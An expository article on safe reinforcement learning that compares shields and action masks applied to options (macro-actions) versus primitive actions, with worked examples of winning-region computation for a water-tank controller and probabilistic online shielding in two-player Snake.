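# Shields and action masks on macro-actions and on primitive actions in safe reinforcement learning

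## What options, shields and action masks are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some errors are unacceptable even once on a real car or power grid. Safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods meant to prevent such errors or at least make them rare. Many of these methods put a separate check between the agent's choice and the machine's action.

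Some agents choose single actions that last one time step, while others choose among longer behaviours, called macro-actions or options, such as changing lane or driving to the next junction. A designer can check either kind. Most published systems check only one, so direct comparisons are scarce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a simulated city.

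### Decisions one step at a time

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent learns by searching for a policy with high expected discounted reward. The actions here are primitive actions, the smallest choices the agent can make, and each lasts one time step.

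Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone moving over a grid in a southwest wind. Each cell of the grid is a state. In one corner of the grid, the drone can fly north or east, and it hits a building if it enters cell 5A or 5B. From 4A, right beside the building, flying north takes the drone to 4B with probability p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B. Flying east from 4A always causes a crash, in either 5A or 5B. From 3A, one column further back, neither action can cause a crash on the next move. Flying east from there leads to 4A or, if the wind diverts the drone, to 4B.

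### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the longer behaviours their standard form. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- an internal policy π, which picks primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends on arriving there.

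Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, its termination condition is that the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door. For the drone, one could define an option "fly east to column 4". It can start in 1A, 2A or 3A, always picks east, and ends with certainty when it reaches column 4 and never earlier.

A primitive action is an option that always ends after one step, so anything proved about checking options also holds for checking primitive actions.

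An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals. "Fly east to column 4" takes one step from 3A and three from 1A, and an option with a random ending can take a different number of steps each time. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent these intervals, but a semi-Markov decision process can, because it specifies a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it for each state and choice. Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process plus any fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. If an option lasts k steps, the agent adds up the discounted reward along the way and multiplies the value of the final state by γ^k.

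While an option is running, an observer cannot predict the agent's next action from the current state alone. Sutton and colleagues point out that picking up an object and putting it down can pass through the same state but require opposite actions there. Any check on a running option therefore has to take into account which option it is. The semi-Markov description also records only each option's start, end, duration and total reward, so it omits a near miss halfway through unless the designer has included near misses in the reward or the state.

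### Shields, masks and filters

A shield is a runtime component that blocks, replaces or reweights choices that it classifies as unsafe under a stated safety specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea from formal verification to learning agents. They require a shield to enforce the specification at all times and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct an unsafe action afterward. In both cases it acts on primitive actions at every time step, so it is a primitive-level check. An option-level check acts when the agent chooses an option.

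A shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before anything abnormal has happened. The drone in 4A is in the same trouble, because both of its actions can end in the building. A shield that promises absolute safety must therefore keep the drone out of 4A in the first place. The winning region is the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does, and such a shield permits only choices that stay inside it. (Designers compute the region by working backwards from the unsafe states.)

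The same demand applies to options, where it is easy to miss. Suppose p is 0.9 and the drone starts "fly east to column 4" in 1A. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.73, the wind never deflects the drone, and the option ends with it undamaged in 4A. That flight would pass a check that covers only crashes before the option ends, so the check must also cover where the option leaves the drone.

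An action mask is one way to build a shield. It is a list of currently forbidden choices, applied before the policy chooses. Let m(s, a) be 0 if action a is forbidden in state s and 1 otherwise. The masked policy is

π′(a | s) = m(s, a) π(a | s) ÷ Σ m(s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. In words: set the blocked probabilities to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to one. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions at 0.25 each. Forbidding the third gives 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. In practice the policy is a neural network that produces a raw score for each action, and the program overwrites the forbidden score with a huge negative number before converting scores to probabilities. Huang and Ontañón were writing about moves that break the rules of a game rather than about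 dangerous ones, but the arithmetic is identical. They also show a side effect that matters for safety: the forbidden action's score receives a gradient of zero, so the policy learns nothing about that action from that decision.

A softer version replaces the mask's zeros and ones with probabilities of being safe. Ascari and colleagues do this for options, using safety estimates that the agent learns. If the policy is evenly split between two options whose chances of being safe are 0.9 and 0.3, reweighting changes the split to 0.75 and 0.25, so the riskier option stays possible. Only the ratios between these probabilities matter, so if every available option had a 0.1 chance of being safe, reweighting would leave the policy unchanged. When a hard mask blocks everything, the denominator is zero and the agent has no choice left, so the designer must supply a fallback behaviour known to be safe.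 Könighofer and colleagues mention braking or landing, or else allowing only the least risky action, which is a weaker safeguard.

In continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a steering angle or a motor torque, engineers more often speak of a safety filter. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as a supervisor that monitors the system continuously and adjusts planned actions when necessary. In the common minimal-change form, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls action projection, the filter executes the verified-safe action closest to the proposed one, so a safe proposal passes through unchanged. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which discrete choices such as opening a door, docking with a battery charger or fetching a cup often lack. That is one reason to expect masks on options and filters on the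 continuous primitive actions underneath them. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter also needs fresh state estimates, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

An option's initiation set acts as a mask. Outside that set the option has probability zero, and the policy divides its probability among the options that remain. Designers mostly use initiation sets to limit an option to states where it can succeed, as with the door. They could also remove every state in which starting the option would be unsafe, which would make the initiation set an option-level shield. Many systems don't restrict initiation sets. In the setup of Ascari and colleagues, for instance, every option can start in any state, and only the shield enforces safety.

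### Penalising risk instead of blocking it

Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning into methods that reshape the reward, methods that add a second cost function, and shields. Only shields act directly on the agent's choice of action. The other methods change the agent's objective but still let it take any action.

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, in *Safe Option-Critic*, show what this looks like with options. Their agent learns its options from experience while maximising

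expected return + ψ × controllability.

Controllability is the negative of the expected squared temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the agent predicted for a state and option and the revised estimate one step later. A larger weight ψ pushes the agent away from options whose results remain hard to predict. But nothing blocks a bad option at run time. Every option may start in any state, and the safety term doesn't change the learning rule for termination, so it adds no incentive to stop early. The term also penalizes unpredictability rather than harm itself, so an option that did the same damage every time, with the same reward, would soon produce almost no error and almost no penalty.

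Krasowski and colleagues use the term "soft constraints" for methods that put safety into the objective. These methods tend to produce safer policies after enough training, but they permit unsafe behaviour during training and don't guarantee safety afterwards. However, they don't need a model of the environment, and they may well be the better choice where mistakes do little harm.

### Three separate questions about a check

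"Option-level" and "primitive-level" say what a check judges. They are easily taken to settle two further matters that they leave open. A designer has to answer all three of these:

- Does the check judge options or primitive actions?
- Does it run once, when an option starts, or at every step?
- Can it end a running option early?

The simplest option-level mask checks an option only once, at the start, while the simplest primitive-level shield checks every action at every step. A mask or shield can also check at every step whether it is still safe to continue the current option, or check primitive actions in advance by simulating the option's internal policy before the option starts. That simulation is only as good as its forecast, which may miss events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road at the fourth step.

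Interruption means ending an option before its own termination rule does. Sutton and colleagues studied it as a way to increase reward. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing the option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again looks better. They prove that the resulting policy is never worse in expected reward than the one that always runs its options to termination. The theorem doesn't cover safety unless the reward reflects harm, but a safety check can use the same mechanism to force termination when continuing becomes unsafe. The check must interrupt the option while the agent still has something safe to switch to.

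A primitive-level shield can also override one action and let the option continue. Sutton and colleagues note that an option's policy need only be defined on the states where the option may start, provided that the option always ends when it leaves them. An override can therefore move the system into a state where the option has no sensible next action, so the termination rule has to end the option there. A check that runs at every step but can neither interrupt the option nor override its actions can only give a warning.

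### Coverage and conservatism

A check can be judged by its coverage and its conservatism. Coverage is the share of possible unsafe events that it would prevent, and conservatism is the extent to which it forbids behaviour that would have been safe. High coverage or low conservatism is easy to achieve alone, since forbidding all movement prevents every collision and forbidding nothing never blocks safe behaviour.

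Krasowski and colleagues define conservatism in terms of sets. The actions that a verification method can prove safe are a subset of the actions that really are safe, and the agent loses the safe actions outside that subset. A sound method blocks every action that is unsafe in its model, so its coverage is complete only with respect to that model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that this limit applies to all of a shield's guarantees. A shield can keep the system out of every state labelled "collision" and still offer no protection when a camera fails to recognise an obstacle. Probabilistic shields use a threshold, ε, to balance coverage against conservatism. The shield permits an action if the agent, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps at or below ε. Raising ε makes the shield less conservative but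 reduces its coverage.

Placement affects both quantities. Suppose only the last step of a ten-step option is dangerous. An option-level mask that detects the danger forbids all ten steps, while a primitive-level check with enough lookahead can allow the harmless ones and intervene while the danger can still be avoided. A check that runs only at the start of the option cannot prevent a danger that becomes foreseeable later. The limit set by the menu of options should not count as conservatism, because an agent that can only choose among a few options may be unable to match the best policy over primitive actions even without a check.

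During training, the agent starts with a poor policy and proposes many unsafe actions, so the number of accidents depends largely on the check's coverage. Conservatism limits what the agent experiences, so if the best policy relies on safe behaviour that the check forbids, the agent will not find it. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields often speed up learning, since the agent wastes less time on disasters, but they warn that a restrictive shield can slow it down. In deployment, the policy is better and dangerous moments are rarer, but the consequences are real, and excess caution reduces performance every day, as when a vehicle waits at a junction it could have crossed. The operator also can't assume that the trained policy no longer needs its shield, because the policy got no gradient from the choices that a mask blocked and may never have learned to avoid them.

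## Computing a shield for a water tank, by single action and by option

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' test cases is a hot-water storage tank, simple enough that a reader can work out its shield by hand. The agent controls only an inflow valve, which it sets to open or closed once per second. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and the agent cannot control how much. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is. The agent doesn't know this relationship in advance, so its task is to learn which water levels take little energy to heat.

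Safety is a separate matter. The tank holds 100 litres and may neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear on the valve, the agent must also keep every new setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

- G(level > 0)
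- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The last line means that if the valve is closed now and open one second from now, it must still be open two and three seconds from now.

### Turning the specification into a game

An observer can check the two level conditions by looking at the tank at a single moment, but needs memory to check the valve conditions. When the valve is open and the level is 50, for example, whether the agent may close the valve depends on when it last opened it. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) show that a shield for a rule about k + 1 consecutive states has to store the last k states, and they prove that fewer are not enough in general. The valve rule covers four consecutive settings, so three past settings are enough. Of the eight possible sequences of three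 settings, open–closed–open and closed–open–closed already break the rule. The other six correspond to a valve that is open or closed and has to stay that way for two more seconds, for one more, or not at all. *Invariance in Constrained Switching* (2017) describes the general method, which turns a system with N modes and a minimum stay of τ steps in each into one that can switch freely among N × τ modes, here 2 × 3.

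The synthesis also needs a model of the water, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It must allow everything that the real tank could do, and it may allow more. It leaves out the heater, because energy use has no bearing on safety. From the flow limits, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres during a second with the valve open, and by between −1 and 0 with it closed. The model contains no information on how likely each change is. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this step as exchanging probabilities for possibilities, so that a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one. (Shields with a probability threshold keep the likelihoods and are less strict.)

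Combining the six valve states with the water levels gives a two-player game. At every step the environment chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller sets the valve. The controller loses if the game ever reaches a state that violates the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues report a game with 602 states, which fits six valve states times a hundred levels, plus two special states. One is an error state that represents every violation. The other, which they call paradise, represents every case in which the tank behaves in a way the abstraction rules out, and the controller wins automatically there.

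### The winning region as a greatest fixed point

Let F be the set of states that satisfy the specification, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states that could follow when the controller takes action a in state s. For any set of states X, define

Pre(X) = { s in F : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ X }.

Pre(X) contains the safe states from which the controller can ensure that the next state lies in X. The computation starts with X = F and repeatedly replaces X with Pre(X) until X stops changing. The first round removes the states in which every action could lead to a violation on the next step. Each later round removes the states in which every action could lead to a state already removed. X can only shrink, so with finitely many states the loop must end. *GenSys* (2021) runs the same loop on infinite state spaces, where it may never end, and guarantees the winning region only if the loop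 ends.

The final set W is a fixed point of Pre, meaning that W = Pre(W). The empty set is also a fixed point, but it is useless for a shield because it contains no states. Starting from all of F gives the greatest fixed point, which is the winning region. The environment can force a violation from every state outside W, so the shield allows action a in state s exactly when Post(s, a) ⊆ W, that is, when every possible successor is in W.

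Suppose that in a simplified tank the level rises by exactly 2 litres per step with the valve open and falls by exactly 1 with it closed, all levels from 0 to 100 are safe, and the three-step valve rule applies. With 101 levels and six valve states, there are 606 combinations. Round one removes levels 99 and 100 wherever the valve must stay open for at least one more step, since that step would raise the level to 101 or 102. It also removes level 0 wherever the valve must stay closed for at least one more step. Round two removes levels 97 and 98 where the valve must stay open for two more steps, because the next step leads to 99 or 100 with one open step left. It likewise removes level 1 where the valve must stay closed for two more steps. Round three removes nothing, so the loop stops with 597 combinations left.

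| Valve | Steps it must still hold | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 0 to 96 |
| Open | 1 | 0 to 98 |
| Open | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| Closed | 2 | 2 to 100 |
| Closed | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 to 100 |

Opening a free valve at level L leads to level L + 2 with two steps still to hold. That combination is in the region only if L + 2 is at most 96, so the shield allows opening only at levels up to 94. A filter that looks one step ahead would allow opening at 98 because the next level, 100, is safe, even though the valve must then stay open and the level rises to 102. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) gives the same reason for checking beyond the next state, which may satisfy the safety property but leave no way to keep satisfying it.

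The thresholds for the original tank follow from the same arithmetic. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks opening the valve above level 93, and when the water runs low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Their specification requires the level to stay strictly below 100, and 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. At the lower end, 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, the lowest whole number above zero.

They prove that a shield built in this way never permits a violation as long as the abstraction holds, and that it always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it forbids an action only if, in some possible tank consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action creates a risk of violation that no later behaviour can remove. Permitting more actions would require a more precise model. Brorholt and colleagues state that each model and specification has a unique most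 permissive shield, which allows every action that any other valid shield allows.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second, then trained agents using Q-learning and SARSA, with and without the shield. All the agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. The agents chose only primitive actions, so these results are evidence for a primitive-level check and don't show how an option-level check would have performed.

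### The same algorithm for options

Alshiekh and colleagues do not apply their algorithm to options. The extension and worked numbers below are original derivations from their definitions, not published results.

Suppose the agent starts option o in state s. Let Path(s, o) be the set of all states that the option could pass through, including the last, and let End(s, o) be the set of all states in which it could terminate. A search for both sets starts from s, adds every state that could follow the option's next action, and repeats this from each new state unless the option is certain to terminate there. If the option's internal policy is random, the search includes every action with nonzero probability. If the probability of terminating in a state is strictly between 0 and 1, that state belongs to End(s, o) and the search also continues beyond it. If an option counts steps, as "open for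 10 steps" does, the state must include a step counter during the search.

The option-level version of Pre is

OptPre(X) = { s in F : some option o available in s has Path(s, o) ⊆ F and End(s, o) ⊆ X }.

Starting again from X = F, we apply OptPre until X stops changing. The result, V, is the option-level winning region. The shield allows option o in state s when every state on every possible execution is safe and every possible end state lies in V.

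This shield is sound because an agent in V always has at least one allowed option, and every allowed option visits only safe states and returns the system to V when it ends. An option that never ends is also acceptable if every state it visits is safe, although a designer who wants a finite search will prefer options with a maximum length. For a one-step option, Path and End contain the same successor states, so the rule reduces to the one for primitive actions.

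Control theorists have studied the special case of an option that repeats one primitive action M times. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) defines a set of states from which a controller that holds each input for M steps can satisfy the constraints forever, including at the time steps between decisions. V generalises this set to options that change actions as they run and end according to their own termination rules.

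### Checking the whole path

In the simplified tank without the valve rule, a single opening is safe up to level 98, where it takes the water to exactly 100. "Open for 10 steps" adds 20 litres, so it is safe only up to level 80. In both cases the water level only rises, so the highest level comes last and checking the end state would have been enough.

Checking only the end state no longer works when an option reverses direction. The option "open for 5 steps, then close for 10" adds 10 litres and then removes 10, so it always ends at the level where it began. If it starts at 95, the level rises to 105, above the limit of 100, before returning to 95. A check of end states would allow this option at every level from 0 to 100, but a check of whole paths allows it only up to 90.

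A designer could easily build the weaker check by accident, by computing the shield from the semi-Markov description alone, which leaves out the peak. Digital control of continuous machines has a similar problem. According to *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), designs that treat time as discrete steps guarantee safety only when the controller updates, and the system can violate its limits between updates, while the control signal stays constant.

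### When the shield blocks every option

A safe path isn't sufficient either. Suppose the agent has only two options, "open for 10 steps" and "close for 90 steps", and the level is 85. Opening for 10 steps would raise the level to 105, and closing for 90 would empty the tank (the calculated level is −5), so the shield has to block both. An agent with primitive actions could stay safe indefinitely by repeatedly opening once and closing twice, which returns the level to 85.

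The agent can reach 85 if the check tests only the path an option takes and ignores what comes after it. Suppose the agent starts at 5. "Open for 10 steps" is safe there and takes the water to 25. It is safe again at 25, 45 and 65, so every choice on the way to 85 passes the check, but at 85 no option passes.

The condition on end states prevents this, but it is expensive. Here is what the fixed-point computation does with the two options:

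- Round one removes levels 81 to 89, where neither option is safe.
- Rounds two to five remove levels 61 to 69, 41 to 49, 21 to 29 and 1 to 9, from which opening leads, sooner or later, to 81 to 89.
- Round six removes 91 to 99, because closing for 90 steps from there ends between 1 and 9.
- Rounds seven to ten remove 71 to 79, 51 to 59, 31 to 39 and 11 to 19, from which opening leads to 91 to 99.

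Only the eleven multiples of 10 from 0 to 100 remain. The agent can continue forever from any of these levels, for example by going from 10 through 30, 50, 70 and 90 down to 0, then through 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 100, and back to 10. It cannot continue forever from the other ninety levels, although the primitive-level winning region contains all 101.

With the uncertain flows of the original tank, even those eleven drop out of V. The level may then rise by anything from 0 to 20 litres during ten seconds with the valve open, so the environment determines where the option ends. Levels 80 to 90 drop out first because the specification's limits are strict. All levels from 91 up drop out next, because 90 seconds with the valve closed could end anywhere from the starting level to 90 litres below it, including between 80 and 90. Levels 60 to 79 drop out at the same step, because opening the valve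 could also bring the level into that range. The remaining levels drop out in blocks of twenty until V is empty. No starting level is acceptable with these two options, while single valve settings can keep the same tank safe from every level between 1 and 99 as long as the valve is free to move.

The problem comes from the set of options, since under these rules the shield forbids only what it has to. In the simplified tank, adding the option "close for 1 step" restores all 101 levels, because the agent can lower the water a litre at a time to 80 or below and then open. Options can also end according to the water level instead of the clock. "Open until the level reaches 90" and "close until it falls to 10" are safe in the original tank as well, with a minimum of three seconds each to satisfy the valve rule. The level is checked at every step, so the environment cannot push the water more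 than a few litres past the option's limit. An option-level check is therefore much more restrictive when options run without checking the state than when they respond to it.

Once the agent is at 85 with the two long options, it needs a fallback other than those options, because each is certain to break the specification by five litres. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, switches to the least unsafe actions when no action meets its risk limit. That rule is sensible when the risks differ, but at 85 it could only choose between two equal violations.

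Ascari and colleagues' method for shielding options computes a safety score over the option's whole path. It multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe and averages the product over the possible executions. The product stops when the option ends, so the score includes the condition on Path but omits the condition on End. An option with a high score can therefore still end in a state with no good continuation.

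### How the two regions are related

Every state in V is also in W (V ⊆ W). From any state in V, choosing allowed options and running each to its end keeps the system safe, whatever the environment does. This is also a strategy for choosing primitive actions, and W contains every state from which some such strategy keeps the system safe. This strategy needs a record of which option is running, but in a game of this kind any state that can be won with memory can also be won without it. If the menu includes every primitive action as a one-step option, the two regions are equal.

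The agent can have less freedom with options than with single actions even when the regions V and W are equal. With the options "open for 10", "close for 90" and "close for 1", for example, V = W, but the agent cannot add two litres at level 90. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory concerned with restricting systems as little as possible, has a stronger requirement than equal regions, called "hierarchical consistency". *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) describes it as the requirement that a high-level supervisor, running together with the low-level system, be as permissive as the best low-level one and never bring the system to a standstill. The tank with long options does not meet this requirement, even when V = W.

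Shorter options are safer in the tank, where "open for k steps" is allowed up to level 100 − 2k, but this is not true of every system. *An Adaptive-Sampling Control Framework for Constrained Linear Systems with Robust Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a counterexample. Its system oscillates with a period of 12 steps, and the effect of a held input depends on where in the cycle the hold ends. A controller that holds each input for 8 or 10 steps can keep this system safe from some starting states, but one that holds each input for 6 steps cannot keep it safe from any. A designer therefore has to compute V for the actual menu rather than infer it from a menu with longer options.

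### Getting the lost states back by interruption

If the agent may interrupt an option and switch to primitive actions, the system can stay in W from any starting state in W, including all those that V leaves out. At every step, the shield now checks the running option's next primitive action a, and the option continues if Post(s, a) ⊆ W. Otherwise the shield interrupts the option and the agent takes an allowed primitive action, which always exists because the system is in W.

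At level 85, the agent can now start "open for 10 steps". The water rises to 99 over seven steps. The eighth would take it to 101, so the check interrupts the option and the agent closes the valve. If the three-step rule applies, the check must use the version of W that tracks the valve. It then blocks the option from starting above level 94, because an interruption in the first two steps would come too early for the valve to close. From 94, the option runs for three steps and stops when the water reaches 100.

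Interruption also never cuts short an option that the stricter shield would have allowed. If an option is allowed under V, then at any point during its run the agent can stay safe by finishing the option and continuing with allowed ones. Every state that the run could visit is therefore in W, so the check never interrupts it.

The fallback need not be a separate set of actions, because starting "close for 90 steps" and interrupting it after one step is the same as closing for one step. An agent that can start either long option anywhere and interrupt it at will can therefore do everything that an agent with primitive actions can do. *An Adaptive-Sampling Control Framework for Constrained Linear Systems with Robust Safety Guarantees* has a similar result. A controller can always switch immediately from a long hold to single-step control, but lengthening a hold takes preparation. In the paper's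 example, the fastest way to go from holds of 8 steps to holds of 10 is to use single-step control for 6 steps in between, while the direct change takes 16 steps.

Interruption requires computing W, as a primitive-level shield does, and running a check at every step. It therefore doesn't help a designer who chose an option-level check because W was too large to compute.

### What the guarantees assume

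Neither guarantee applies once the real tank does something that the abstraction rules out, which puts the game in its paradise state. Suppose a worn valve lets in 2.5 litres per second instead of at most 2. Opening the valve at level 93 for the required three seconds, with no outflow, could then bring the tank to 100.5 litres and make it overflow.

Such an error does more damage under an option-level check. In the simplified tank without the valve rule, suppose the true rise is 2.5 litres per step. The primitive-level shield checks the level before every step and blocks opening above 98 litres, so the water never goes beyond 100.5. The option-level shield still allows "open for 10 steps" at 80, and the water reaches 105, because the half-litre error adds up over ten steps without another check. The option-level shield therefore needs a safety margin of five litres, while half a litre would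 be enough for the primitive-level shield.

The model also has to turn a continuous quantity into finitely many states, and doing this cautiously can rule out safe actions. Brorholt divides the state space into squares and forbids an action throughout a square if it could be unsafe from even one point inside. In one of his examples, a game, the player has to cover a fixed distance in a fixed time by choosing fast or slow moves of slightly random length. Always moving fast is a winning strategy, but with squares of side 0.1 or 0.05 the computation found no safe action even at the start. It found some only when the side was reduced to 0.02. In his other example, the player has to keep a ball bouncing with a hammer. He could not calculate the reachable squares exactly, so he simulated the ball from 256 points in each square. He saw no violations in his experiments with the resulting shield,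 but he acknowledges that the method has no formal guarantee, because a point he did not try could lead to a square he did not find. A designer who fills in Path and End by simulating options takes the same risk.

The specification also has to be complete. The tank's formula contains nothing about temperature, so neither shield would prevent the heater from scalding someone. If the designer had forgotten the valve rule, the primitive-level shield would have let the agent open the valve at levels up to 97 and switch it every second. The option-level shield would still have protected the valve, provided that every option held its setting for at least three seconds. That protection comes from the design of the options, and adding a shorter option would remove it.

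The option-level shield also depends on options executing as modelled. If "open for 10 steps" runs for one step too long from level 80, the water reaches 102. The condition also fails if a robot drifts off its option's intended path, or if a second safety component overrides one of the option's actions midway, because the override may take the option through states that are not in Path. If the agent is still learning its options' internal policies, Path and End can change with every update. The designer then has to either recompute V each time or run the original search over every action the policy might learn to take. The second approach is safe throughout training, but it makes Path and End larger and the shield stricter than any single policy would require.

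## Computing a shield between decisions in two-player Snake

When an agent shares a space with other moving agents, nearly every move carries some small chance of a collision, so a shield that ignores likelihoods, like the water tank's, can forbid almost everything. A probabilistic shield calculates the chance of a collision and blocks a choice only when that chance is too high. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) computed such shields in advance for Pac-Man in *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs*. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) computed them piece by piece during play, for a two-player version of Snake, in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*.

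Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of their own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), each player has five apples to eat. The learning agent picks a direction only at crossings and corners, then follows the corridor to the next crossing or corner. Its shield checks whole corridors, so it operates at the option level.

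### Corridors as options

The method represents the maze, called the arena, as a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are single moves between neighbouring places. The shielded agent is called the avatar, and every other agent is an adversary. All agents move by performing tasks, which are fixed sequences of moves. In a small example map, the avatar at crossing (1,3) has three tasks: four moves along a corridor to (5,3), two moves to (1,1), or two moves to (1,5). Each task ends at a place where the avatar must choose again. A task is therefore a very simple option that starts at one place, has a policy that follows a list of moves, and ends when the list runs out.

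The safety model records where every agent is, which moves it has left, and whose turn it is. A decision state is one in which it is the avatar's turn and the avatar has no moves left. Adversaries choose their tasks at random, with probabilities the designer must supply. Jansen and colleagues estimated these probabilities by watching adversaries in small arenas and counting how often they took each edge, with separate counts for different relative positions of the avatar, such as near or far.

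The model leaves out everything that affects only the score. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, report that this reduces the number of states for one Pac-Man maze from about 10^50 to about 10^12. In the 2018 version of their work, an edge could take several steps, which made it an option. In the 2020 version, the avatar makes a new decision at every turn, so the shield formally checks primitive actions.

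Snake is a favourable case for checking options because a snake in the middle of a corridor can only go forward. It cannot stop, and if it turns back it hits its own body. Checking only at crossings therefore loses nothing compared with checking at every step. A warehouse robot, however, might be able to brake halfway down an aisle. Because the online method never interrupts a task, the robot would keep going even after another vehicle had entered the aisle from the far end.

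### Using one corridor to check the next

The online method does its calculations while the avatar is busy with the task it has already chosen:

1. The avatar commits to a task t, which takes |t| moves and leads to a known crossing.
2. For each task t′ available at that crossing, the program builds a small model of the near future. The model starts from the current positions. For |t| moves only the adversaries make choices. Then the avatar has to take t′, and the model continues for a horizon of h turns after the crossing.
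3. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in such models, finds the lowest achievable chance of a violation. This number is the task's valuation, val(t′).
4. When the avatar arrives, the shield removes the tasks whose valuation is too high, and the agent chooses among the rest.

The model checker works backwards from the horizon. A collision has risk 1, and a state that reaches the horizon without one has risk 0. The risk of any other state is the probability-weighted average over the possible choices if an adversary chooses there, and the minimum over the available tasks if the avatar does. Time only runs forward in these models, so they contain no loops, which keeps the calculation efficient.

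An option's valuation counts any collision along the corridor and any that follows within the horizon, so it also covers, for a limited time, the situation the avatar is in after the option ends.

Because the calculation starts early, it has to average over positions that the other snake may never reach. Suppose the other snake has a 0.1 chance of being near the left corridor when the avatar arrives, and that going left would then cause a collision with probability 0.9. If going left is otherwise harmless, its valuation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Once the other snake turns that way, the risk is 0.9, but the stored value is still 0.09. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recalculate after an adversary's decision if enough time remains. This takes little computation, because the program can reuse most of the earlier results and only has to change the starting state.

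They timed 200 shield computations for each combination of snake length and horizon. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes, since the time grows exponentially with the horizon. Computing the largest Pac-Man shield in advance took about six hours with a horizon of 10, but that maze had four ghosts and a different computer was used, so the two times show a difference in scale, not a measured speed-up. The online method saves time by analysing only the decisions the avatar is about to face.

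The method stops working if every state is a decision state, because there is almost no time between decisions and the models become far larger. Suppose each crossing offers two exits and crossings are five moves apart. A horizon of 15 moves then contains three choices, which give 8 routes. With a choice at every move, it contains 2^15 = 32,768 routes. For two snakes, the number of combinations grows from 64 to over a billion if routes that lead to the same positions are not merged. Options make this shield feasible because they reduce the number of choices and provide time to analyse them.

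The paper gives no upper limit on how long a single computation can take. It recommends the method only where the time between decisions is, on average, longer than the computation time, and where the agent can safely wait if a result is late.

### A threshold relative to the safest choice

Let val(t) be the valuation of task t, and let optval be the lowest valuation among the available tasks. The 2022 shield allows t exactly when

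δ × val(t) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest tasks remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The 2018 paper uses the same letter for a different rule. There val(t) is the highest achievable chance of staying safe, optval is the largest such value, and the shield allows t when

val(t) ≥ δ × optval.

The two rules can disagree completely. The following example applies both to two invented crossings with three corridors each, at δ = 0.5.

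| Chance of collision in each corridor | Corridors that the 2018 rule allows | Corridors that the 2022 rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 | all three | only 0.02 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.70 | all three |

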